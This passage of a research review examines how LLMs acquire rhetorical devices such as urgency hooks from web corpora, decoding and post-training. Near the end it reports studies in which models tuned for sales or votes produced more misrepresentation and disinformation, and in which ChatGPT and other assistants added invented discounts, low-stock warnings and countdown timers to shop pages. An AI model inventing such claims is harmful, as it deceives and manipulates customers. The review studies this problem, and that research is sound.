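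The experiments covered only factual answers, so applying this result to rhetoric is an extrapolation. The extrapolation seems safest for urgency hooks, which a model can probably predict from the first lines of a sales page. A model may have more trouble matching the rate of selective comparisons, because they depend on what the rest of the text will leave out.

### The mixture formula

The weighted sum introduced earlier gave each genre a fixed share of a model's answers. For a base model, these shares depend on the prompt:

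P(device | prompt) = Σ P(genre | prompt) × P(device | genre, prompt)

How often a base model uses a rhetorical device depends on the probability that it continues the prompt in a given genre and on the device's rate within that genre. That rate also depends on the prompt. For example, a product page about a clearance sale is more likely to mention a deadline than a product page about a piano.

Suppose marketing makes up 10% of the pages in a corpus, and an urgency hook appears on 40% of marketing pages and 1% of all others. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1%, or 4.9%. Assume also that a base model has learned these frequencies exactly and that the prompt changes only how likely each genre is. If the prompt makes marketing 90% likely, as the opening of a product page might, 36.1% of the pages the model generates will contain the hook. If it makes marketing 1% likely, as the opening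 of an encyclopedia entry might, about 1.4% will.

Now suppose the developers delete half of the marketing pages before training. Marketing falls to 5 of every 95 remaining pages, and the overall rate falls to about 3.1%. The rate within marketing is still 40%, because the deletion did not change the pages that remain. The effect on each prompt follows from Bayes' rule. Halving the marketing pages halves the odds that a given opening comes from one, so odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1:

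| Prompt | Chance of marketing, before and after | Rate of urgency hooks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None (a random page) | 10% → 5.3% | 4.9% → 3.1% |
| Opening of a product page | 90% → 82% | 36.1% → 32.9% |
| Opening of an encyclopedia entry | 1% → 0.5% | 1.4% → 1.2% |

The overall rate falls by more than a third, but the rate after a product-page opening falls by only about a tenth. When a prompt clearly identifies the genre, the amount of that genre in the corpus matters much less than how its authors write.

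### Tests of whether base models reproduce their corpora

Several groups have checked whether base models reproduce the genres and sources in their training text, though nobody has tested the formula on urgency hooks. Mansour and Heckel used three base models, each trained on a single filtered web corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 texts per model, starting each from a single token to avoid steering the output. The token was drawn from those that begin documents in the model's own corpus. A classifier trained only on the original corpora then predicted which corpus each text's model had been trained on.

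The classifier identified the corpus behind the models' generated text correctly 89.15% of the time, against 89.76% for real text from the corpora and 33% for random guessing. The models had therefore reproduced the features that distinguish the corpora almost intact. Some of these features are trivial, however. The software that extracted DCLM's text often put blank lines between sentences, and a model can copy the blank lines without copying the corpus's rate of emotional appeals. The imitation was also imperfect, since another set of classifiers could tell generated text from real text from the same corpus about 90% of the time.

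In a second experiment, Mansour and Heckel tested whether a model's output also reveals how much of each source it was trained on. They used two models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on SlimPajama, a corpus with seven sources and published proportions. One model was trained on all seven sources, and the other on only four of them (books, GitHub code, Common Crawl and Wikipedia). They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting from random tokens, and classified them by source. The shares came close to the true proportions for most sources. The main error was that the classifier labelled some Common Crawl text as C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl. They also ran the seven-source classifier on the output of the four-source model, and it labelled almost none of the text as research papers or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data.

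Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more models in *LLMSurgeon*. They classified texts generated from neutral prompts and corrected for the classifier's errors with a many-genre version of the sensitivity and specificity formula. Their method assumes that a genre may be more or less common in a model's output than in its corpus, but is written the same way in both. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, with 100% being a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was about 94% for OLMo-1B and 95% for the smallest LLaMA model. It was only 62–66% for models trained on the Pile, which they divided into 17 categories.

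High overlap can hide large errors in small categories. For OLMo-1B, Luo and colleagues estimated a web share of 84.0%, close to the true 81.1%. But they estimated Stack Exchange at 0.08% instead of 2.9%, and Wikipedia at 2.0% instead of 0.1%. The classifier may have caused some of this error, but a model could still use a device that occurs mainly in a small genre at a rate far from the corpus rate, even when the mixture as a whole looks right.

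They also ran a controlled experiment, training small GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens and replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the text with toxic prompts. From the models' output, they estimated toxic shares of 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates rose nearly in step with the true shares, but each was two to three points too high, which could reflect a roughly constant rate of false positives. A study of rhetoric could run a similar experiment by adding known amounts of text with urgency hooks.

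The most direct evidence on style comes from Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each base model, starting from only the marker that begins a document. For models trained on three open corpora, they then measured how closely features of the output correlated with the same features of the training data (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none):

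| Feature | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of web text | 0.92 |
| Share of reference text | 0.83 |
| Share of academic text | 0.82 |
| Conjunctions | 0.69 |
| Share of code | 0.68 |
| Question words | 0.55 |
| Imperative verbs | 0.44 |
| Share of books | 0.37 |

Features of style generally followed the corpus less closely than the large genres did. The correlation for imperative verbs matters most here, because urgency hooks often use them, as in "order tonight". But the word list used to count them includes common verbs such as "make" and "get", which are often not commands, and this may partly explain the weak correlation. The correlations also rest on only three corpora. They measure whether models whose corpora contain more of a feature also produce more of it, so a correlation could be perfect even if every model used imperatives twice as often as its corpus.

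### Rare patterns, small models and repeated documents

The loss argument describes a model that has reached the minimum loss, but real models fall short of it, especially on rare text. Measuring the shortfall requires the true probability of a sentence, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore used a trained GPT-2 model as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They sampled a million sequences from it, trained new models on them, and compared the new models' probabilities with GPT-2's.

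The new models gave too little probability to unseen sentences from the language, especially rarer ones, and too much to garbled sentences that the language would hardly ever produce. More training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Models may still use rare devices at the right rate, because a device is a class of many sentences, and a model can get the rate of a whole class right while getting individual sentences wrong. They probably reproduce a stock phrase such as "while stocks last" at about the right rate, since it appears so often. They are more likely to underuse an unusual appeal to pity that is worded differently each time.

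There is surprisingly little evidence that large models match their corpus much better than small ones, even though they have more capacity to fit the data. LeBrun and colleagues found only a slight advantage for a medium-sized GPT-2 over a small one, mostly within the margin of error. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters as they continued Wikipedia passages and stories. The average uncertainty about the next token stays roughly constant throughout human text, but it rose steadily in the models' own text, and the large models were only slightly better than the small ones. Their theory predicts that, for stories, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

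A base model's predictions become less certain as it generates more text because it was trained to continue real text but is now continuing its own. An odd word makes the next one harder to predict, and the errors accumulate. The model may therefore match its corpus well in the first paragraph but less well on the third page, so studies that compare rates of rhetorical devices should use texts of similar length.

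Repeated documents distort the match in another way. Each copy of a page counts separately in the loss, so unless developers remove duplicates, a sales page that appears on a thousand shopping sites has a thousand times the weight of a page that appears once. Repetition can also make a model memorise particular wordings. In the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, a model that had seen its training sentences about five times gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, but its estimates for new sentences remained too low. This is only indirect evidence about duplicated pages, because they repeated the whole training set rather than a few documents.

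### Decoding

Even a model with perfect probabilities can produce the wrong frequencies, because its text also depends on decoding, the method for choosing each token from those probabilities. Chang and Bergen (2023) describe the common methods in *Language Model Behavior*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling chooses at random after adjusting the probabilities. Top-k sampling chooses among the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling chooses among the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*.

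With a temperature of *T*, the adjusted probability of token *i* is:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours tokens that were already likely. Imagine that a single choice between two tokens decides whether a page gets an urgency hook. The table shows how often the hook appears under each method, for three different probabilities in the model:

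| Decoding method | Model gives hook 4.9% | Model gives hook 36.1% | Model gives hook 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4.9% | 36.1% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.4% | 30.7% | 64.1% |
| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | 0% | 36.1% | 60% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Sampling at a low temperature makes common choices more likely and rare ones less likely. Top-p sampling removes the hook, which has a probability of 4.9%, because the plain alternative accounts for more than 90% of the probability.

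Lowering the temperature can also make a minority device more common if the device relies on a stock phrase. Suppose 30% of pages continue with "Order now" and the other 70% continue in 70 plain ways, each with a probability of 1%. At a temperature of 0.7, the share with "Order now" rises to about 65%, and greedy decoding makes it 100%. Marketing relies heavily on stock phrases, so low-temperature or greedy decoding could make a model sound more like an advertisement than its corpus does.

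Developers use these methods because they stop a long text from drifting into nonsense. But Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made the models worse at covering the full range of human text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had to leave out some models at temperature 0 because the models repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph indefinitely. A fair test of what a model learned from its corpus therefore uses a temperature of 1, as Liu and colleagues did, and no top-k or top-p. Readers, however, mostly care about the settings that a service uses.

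### From the overall rate to an assistant's answer

A base model that matches its corpus overall can still use a device far more or less often after a particular prompt. In the invented example, urgency hooks had an overall rate of 4.9%, but their rate ranged from 1.4% to 36.1% depending on the opening. If a second corpus had the same overall rate but spread the hooks evenly across genres, a model trained on it would use them in 4.9% of its continuations of a product page, compared with 36.1% for the first model. Measuring only the overall rates would not reveal this difference.

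The prompt can strongly affect the mixture. When Luo and colleagues replaced their neutral prompts with ones that called for explanatory writing, the overlap fell from 94% to 23% for OLMo-1B, but only from 95% to 91% for the smallest LLaMA model. The size of the effect is therefore hard to predict for a new model.

Longer prompts can keep a model writing in a particular style. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared the continuations with the real ones on six dimensions of style, including overt persuasion. Some models reproduced the original style very closely, and base models generally did so better than instruction-tuned ones. The human texts shifted considerably on the persuasion dimension between their first and second parts, so a continuation that is more or less persuasive than its prompt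 is not necessarily an error.

A chat question calls for a narrow kind of text, mostly explanation and advice. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that this "context shift" is the main reason models overuse features such as headings and the phrase "in conclusion", which are common in formal explanations but rare in the corpus as a whole. Mahapatra gave models prompts on a range of topics and compared the rates of 24 features in their output with the rates in human-written text. For the base model OLMo-1B, the human-written text came from its training corpus, Dolma, and 18 of the 24 features differed from the corpus rate by more than 10%. On average, the features were about eight times as common in the model's output as in the corpus, although one extreme feature accounts for at least half of that average.

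Context shift fits the mixture formula as an explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Mahapatra used a temperature of 0.7, which changes the frequencies by itself, and did not compare the output with explanatory pages from the same corpus. If context shift were the whole explanation, most of the excess would disappear in that comparison.

The relevant rate for the shopper's question about kettles is how often urgency hooks appear in text that follows similar questions. That text may be a tiny part of the corpus, so its rate could differ greatly from the corpus average. The single-token method can't measure the equivalent rate in a finished assistant because, as Mansour and Heckel point out, an assistant given one random token tends to greet the user and offer help.

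## How post-training raises or lowers a device's rate

Post-training can make a rhetorical device that the base model learned from web text more or less common in ordinary answers, or remove it almost entirely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pulls the device's rate towards its rate in a set of example answers. Preference tuning raises or lowers the rate depending on which answers raters prefer.

### Learning from example answers

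SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but applies it to example answers instead of web pages. The loss is therefore lowest when the model uses a device as often as it appears in the example answers to each kind of request. If 2% of the example answers to shopping questions mention a deadline, SFT pushes the model towards 2%, whatever rate it learned from product pages.

SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to add or remove rhetoric. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports a similar conclusion about variety. It found that a fine-tuned model's answers could vary either less or more than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset, and that SFT could bring variety closer to the target in both cases. Many researchers expect fine-tuning to make answers vary too little, which is called mode collapse.

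Other models write many of the example answers, so an assistant can pick up a device from another assistant's writing rather than from the web. The phrase "testament to", a stock phrase of praise, may have spread this way. In the model-written English texts of *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, it appears 222 times per million words, against 7 in the matching human texts. The longer "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in the models' texts and never in the human ones. It comes mainly from instruction-tuned models, which have been through post-training, and is rare or absent in base models. Because models from several companies use the phrase, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* suggests that developers passed it on by training on one another's output. Raters with similar tastes at each company could have had the same effect.

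### What preference tuning does to the odds

Preference tuning rewards a model for answers that raters prefer and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The penalty is a number, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. Without a penalty, the model would do best by always giving the answer with the highest reward. With it, the best compromise for each prompt is:

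P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", because the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. RLHF and DPO share this optimum, although real training may stop before reaching it. The rescaling cancels out in a comparison between an answer that uses a device and an otherwise similar one that does not:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If raters don't care about the device, the gap is zero and the odds stay the same. If they like it, the odds rise, and they rise more when β is small. But a device that the reference model almost never uses will remain rare unless the reward for it is large.

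Under RLVR, a correct solution gets the same reward with or without an emotional appeal, so the formula predicts no change in the odds of an appeal unless appeals tend to accompany correct answers.

An experiment by Juzek and Ward provides a reward gap for the formula. They identified words that Meta's Llama 3.2 3B uses more after post-training than before. They had the post-trained model generate up to 500 versions of each of 50 scientific abstracts, and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They removed versions containing any of 21 notorious words, such as "realm", so that raters would not simply recognise a chatbot's writing.

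The researchers recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks. In the other participants' 4,039 ratings, the version with more of the words was chosen 52.4% of the time.

Converting this percentage into a reward gap requires an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer:

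reward gap = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

With β at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.96), or about 2.6. With β at 0.05, the factor is 6.8. If the reference model wrote the wordier kind of abstract 10% of the time, the tuned model would write it 23% of the time with β at 0.1 and 43% with β at 0.05. These increases would come from a preference of 52.4%, which nobody would notice by reading a few pairs.

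The same calculation gives very different results for two subsets of the pairs:

| Pairs | Raters choosing the version with more of the words | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Change in odds, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52.4% | × 2.6 | × 6.8 |
| Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | × 6.1 | × 37 |
| With "nuanced" | 46.6% | × 0.26 | × 0.07 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate what happened to Llama. Even if all the ratings were independent, the sampling error in the 52.4% would allow a factor from 1.4 to 4.9 at a β of 0.1. The preference is also for a group of words, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. Juzek and Ward could not rule out that raters preferred something else the wordier versions had in common, such as the "It's not about X, it's about Y" pattern.

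Llama's post-trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model, even though raters tended to reject versions containing it. Preference tuning on those raters' judgements should have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" now does. If so, the people who rated Llama's answers may have liked a word that later raters had learned to associate with chatbots. The increase might also have come from the example answers used in SFT.

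A similar experiment with urgency hooks would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of shopping answers that are identical except that one includes a sentence about a deadline, and count how often people choose that one.

### When raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the reward in the formula is usually for familiarity. They call this "typicality bias", explain it with findings from cognitive psychology that people like what they know, and report evidence of it in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the bias as a tendency to favour answers that are more likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. It adds that collecting more ratings does not solve the problem, because even a perfect estimate of raters' tastes would include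 their taste for the conventional.

A base model's probabilities come from pretraining, so the bias provides a route from the corpus to the assistant. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the answer's old probability, and that answers are otherwise equally good. Putting this bonus into the formula gives:

P_new ∝ P_old × exp(α ln P_old / β) = P_old^(1 + α/β)

Preference tuning then raises the old probabilities to a power above 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. If the old model answered a prompt in one style 60% of the time and in another 40% of the time, the tuned model would use the first style 77% of the time, since 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.77. A style with a 30% share against a single alternative would fall to 7%. This calculation assumes that the reference model has much the same probabilities as the base model. If SFT has changed them a lot, the two sets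 enter the formula separately.

The calculation has the same form as sampling at a low temperature, with a power of 3 corresponding to a temperature of one third. But tuning changes the model itself, whereas a user can turn a temperature setting back up. Tuning also acts on whole answers, while temperature acts on one token at a time.

Whether a persuasive device gains or loses depends on how concentrated its wording is. In the earlier example, "Order now" had a probability of 30%, and 70 plain alternatives had 1% each. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises "Order now" to 99.7%, even though the plain alternatives were together more common. If raters respond to the familiarity of particular phrases, stock marketing lines could become much more common. If they respond to the familiarity of the general approach, plain wording would gain instead, because it starts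 with the majority.

Typicality bias also magnifies differences in the pretraining data. If a base model uses a style 60% of the time, a change in the corpus that halves the style's odds lowers its share to 43%. After tuning with a power of 3, which cubes the odds, the same change lowers the share from 77% to 30%. This supports a version of the selection account in which the corpus determines which style is more common and preference tuning widens the gap.

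### Words and grammar before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows how much a feature changed, but usually not which stage of post-training changed it. Juzek and Ward gave both versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted how often each word appeared in the continuations. The post-trained version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million. The base model's rate for "nuanced" rests on only one or two uses, so the size of that increase is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

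The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. Post-training therefore moved the model away from human usage on almost all of these words. The factor of 29 for "underscore" is much larger than the 2.6 or 6.8 in the worked example, so a slight preference for a bundle of words can explain the direction of the change more easily than its size.

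Grammar changed too. In "Do LLMs write like humans?", Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500-word openings by human authors, asked for 500 more words, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "The crowd rose to its feet, cheering wildly", two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Both words describe feelings or atmosphere, which makes them closer to an emotional appeal than "underscore" is, but a writer may need them in a story without trying to persuade anyone.

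*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) also found frequent participial clauses in the opening paragraphs of model-written news stories. The study compared base models from 2023 with instruction-tuned models from 2025. The newer models used less varied vocabulary and grammar, and tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. The two groups also differ in size, training data and prompts, so post-training may explain only part of the difference.

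The overt-persuasion scale used by Milička and colleagues is the most relevant measurement. It combines grammatical signs such as "must", "should" and "if" clauses. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style across their six scales, and on average it differed from the human texts about as much as two halves of the same text differ from each other. The instruction-tuned version completely lost the original style on some texts, which clustered near 7.5 on the persuasion scale, towards the persuasive end. But Milička and colleagues do not include persuasion among the scales on which most models shifted in the same direction, so these texts may reflect one model's failures rather than a general effect of post-training.

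Llama's base version and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 continued the same passage from a memoir about hope differently. The base model wrote plainly about a doctor talking about patients. GPT-4.5 wrote of "soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving", and introduced the list with a dramatic self-correction. This is only one example, and the prompts differed. The base model received only the passage, while GPT-4.5 was also told to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words.

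Such instructions can have a large effect on style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt used in ChatGPT, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt. Some of the gap between base and post-trained models in these studies may therefore come from the prompt.

A change of raters provides better evidence that human feedback matters. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compared Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, because a major supplier of human ratings in Nigeria closed between their releases. The study measured how closely the word pairs in each model's output matched those in Nigerian and American English. Both base models were about equally close to the two varieties. After post-training, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

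Llama 2 also used significantly fewer contractions after post-training. Chooi links this to Nigerian English speakers' preference for a formal style, which signals that the writer is knowledgeable. Meta changed many other things between the two releases, so the closure may not explain the whole difference. But it is hard to explain from web text alone why similar base models moved in opposite directions. If raters can pass on their formality, they can probably also pass on a taste for warmth or emphasis.

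### The case that post-training is not to blame

Mahapatra argues instead that post-training does not cause the artificial style, because none of the changes measured between four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models was statistically significant. The study counted the same 24 features in essays by each model and averaged the ratios of the model's rates to those in the reference corpus. This average was higher in the tuned model for three pairs, rising from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo 1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B. It fell from 12.4 to 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

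The test is too weak to support that conclusion. OLMo's average ratio rose thirteenfold, to 104.6, but the rise was not statistically significant because the ratios vary so much between features. Headings alone account for about 87 of the 104.6, partly because the reference corpus contained hardly any headings in the format that chatbots use. Without the largest ratio in each version, OLMo's average still rises from about 4 to 18. Juzek and Ward also tested words individually in one of the same model pairs, Llama 3.2 3B, and found hundreds of significant changes.

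Of the 13 models Mahapatra tested, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overused "delve into" the most, at about 178 times the rate in the reference corpus. The phrase is so rare in that corpus that a few uses produce a large ratio, and essay topics invite it. Even so, the result shows that a model can have, even before post-training, a habit that people associate with assistants. Llama 3.1 may have picked it up from model-written text in its pretraining data.

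Mahapatra argues that the pretraining objective is a better place to intervene, and trained four small models to test this. Three were trained with a bonus for spreading probability over many tokens, with a weight of 0.1, 1 or 5. The average ratio of a feature's rate to the human rate was 0.63 with no bonus, 0.96 with a weight of 0.1, 2.16 with a weight of 1 and 0.78 with a weight of 5. Mahapatra prefers the heaviest weight, which produced the most varied text. But that model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 48 to 787, so much of the variety could be nonsense. The lightest weight looks more promising, with a perplexity of 54, but an average near 1 can result from overused features offsetting underused ones.

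### Emotion across four stages of training

Li and colleagues came closest to measuring emotional language at each stage of post-training. They cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points and had four versions of OLMo 32B continue them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They repeated this with 330 amateur stories from two other collections. A classifier then gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which they grouped into families. In the results for *The New Yorker*, "conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust:

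| Share of sentences | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

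Conflict and surprise started well above the human level and ended well below it, while neutral sentences more than tripled. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training mutes intense emotion. Conflict and surprise also declined between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, although those comparisons can't show which stage of post-training caused the decline.

Other emotions became more common, however. Fear and sadness rose about fivefold from the base model and finished slightly above the human level, and warmth nearly quadrupled. These feelings matter more than surprise for emotional appeals, since a charity or an insurer is more likely to use pity or fear. The shares must add up to 100%, so part of the increase reflects the collapse of conflict. But fear and sadness also rose between SFT and DPO, when conflict hardly changed. None of these sentences is necessarily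 an appeal to the reader, since a story can describe a frightened character without trying to persuade anyone.

The first step also changes the format of the prompt. The base model received only the beginning of a story, while the later versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. To check how much this mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction as plain text. The combined share of conflict and surprise for *The New Yorker* fell from 79% to 69%, compared with 21% at the end of post-training. The instruction therefore explains only a small part of the change in emotion, but the test did not include the chat format. The instruction explains much more of the change in stylistic variety, which fell from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 with the instruction alone, compared with 0.37 in the final model.

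The steps from SFT onwards all used the same format, so comparing them shows the effect of training more clearly. DPO halved the share of surprise and curiosity. It also reduced the stylistic variation among the model's five continuations of each story, from 83% of the base model's level after SFT to 37%. This fits the prediction that preference tuning concentrates probability on a few favoured styles. RLVR then changed little, as one would expect, since it rewards correct answers regardless of a story's tone. Li and colleagues did not examine the preference data, but they cite a study in which Hamilton and Mimno trace the recurring settings of model-written stories, including lighthouses, to such data.

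The base model's excess of conflict is hard to explain with any simple account of style. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are overrepresented on the web, but a long opening from a *New Yorker* story makes the genre clear, so the mix of genres in the corpus should matter little. The classifier may be partly responsible, since it makes many errors on individual emotions. The base model's continuations also averaged only six sentences, compared with 55 for the human endings, so they may have left out the quieter parts of a story.

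### Training for sales and votes

If raters' tastes determine whether a device becomes more or less common, training on the choices of customers or voters should increase whatever wins them over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two models that had already had ordinary post-training, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

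For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o Mini played 20 different customers, voters or users, each of whom chose one of the two. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages that the majority preferred. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked new messages for misleading or harmful content, and El and Zou validated its judgements against those of people. The percentages show how many messages it flagged before and after this training:

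| Content flagged | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 3.97% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.69% | 0.98% → 1.24% |

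Nine of the ten rates rose, although El and Zou had told the models to remain truthful. Populist rhetoric is the closest to an emotional appeal, since it often arouses anger at an enemy or fear of one. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". Misrepresenting a product is related to selective comparison, but it means making claims that differ from the product description, whereas a selective comparison can be accurate. El and Zou did not count urgency hooks.

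Misrepresentation in the sales pitches increased only slightly. If each of the 1,024 test products received one pitch, Qwen misrepresented about 9 products before training and 15 afterwards, and Llama about 23 and 25. Qwen gained almost no sales from the extra misrepresentation, as its trained version won 50.08% of contests against the original. Llama's trained version won 56.26%. A second training method, which also taught the models to predict what the customers thought of each pitch, had similar effects on average.

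One round of choosing winners should change a device's rate only modestly. Suppose 30% of pitches contain an urgency hook, and a pitch with the hook beats one without it 60% of the time. In a random pair, both pitches contain the hook 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time. The winner therefore contains the hook about 34% of the time (9% + 0.6 × 42%). Fine-tuning on the winners raises the rate by about four percentage points, and repeating the process would raise it further.

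Simulated customers may be easier to persuade than real ones, or may respond to different things. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by showing people pairs of product descriptions and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the description from the model trained with the second method in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This preference is stronger than the one Juzek and Ward found for their bundle of words, but it doesn't show that people were responding to the misleading parts.

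Llama's social media posts, by contrast, contained less disinformation after training. The method does not guarantee that the audience will prefer a false or manipulative message, and the direction of the change depends on what the reward favours. A model rewarded when shoppers buy the kettle may learn to use false deadlines, while one rewarded when they are still satisfied a month later may learn to avoid them. Developers can also penalise the device deliberately. Predicting the direction for a particular assistant requires knowing how its raters responded to the device, but Juzek and Ward point out that developers keep many of their preference datasets private.

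## Do models' emotional appeals, urgency hooks and selective comparisons follow the web?

Few researchers have counted these three devices in models' output, and some of those who did had asked for persuasive text. If a model appeals to fear when asked to write propaganda, that is weak evidence of its default style. The results therefore depend on whether the prompt set a plain task, set a commercial goal such as higher sales, or explicitly asked for persuasion.

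### Urgency on generated shopping pages

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, tested how ChatGPT responds to a commercial goal in an ordinary coding task. Twenty people used the free version to build a web page for an invented shop that sold its own sneaker alongside well-known brands. Half asked for a product overview and half for a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked twice for changes that would sell more of the shop's own shoe or bring in more subscribers. Krauß and colleagues excluded sessions in which a participant named a design element, such as a button, or asked to "force" customers to do something, so the persuasive tactics in the pages came from ChatGPT.

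The first pages contained no urgency, scarcity or discounts. The final pages all contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five:

| Design | Uses on the 20 first pages | Uses on the 20 final pages |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, possibly fake | 0 | 18 |
| Limited-time messages | 0 | 11 |
| Testimonials | 0 | 11 |
| Low-stock messages | 0 | 7 |
| High-demand messages | 0 | 6 |
| Countdown timers | 0 | 2 |
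| Confirmshaming | 0 | 2 |

ChatGPT had no information about the shop's stock or deadlines, so it had no basis for these messages. A developer could treat them as placeholders, but ChatGPT seldom suggested doing so. It mentioned adjusting invented details in three conversations. Only one conversation included a warning that a design might put customers off, and it was about a pre-ticked newsletter box.

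Mathur and colleagues found urgency messages on 3.9% of shopping sites. A model that used them at the same rate would produce 20 pages without any about 45% of the time. The lack of urgency messages on the first pages is therefore consistent with the web rate, but also with a rate of zero. The 20 final pages had eleven limited-time messages, far more than the web rate predicts, even though 3.9% is a lower bound.

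The request for more sales may have made marketing advice more relevant than ordinary shop pages. ChatGPT's explanations read like such advice. One recommended adding messages such as "Offer ends soon!" to create a fear of missing out. Mathur and colleagues found similar language from companies that sell tools to online shops, including an offer to "create a sense of urgency to boost conversions". Urgency is presumably much more common in marketing advice than on the average shop's pages. If so, its frequency in that genre could explain the final pages. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have counted how often marketing advice recommends urgency.

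Two other models also produced limited-time messages when Krauß and colleagues repeated five of the conversations with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final pages contained five and Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained one. ChatGPT had produced three in the same conversations. Gemini's count may be too low, because it sometimes described changes without making them.

### Differences between parts of a shop

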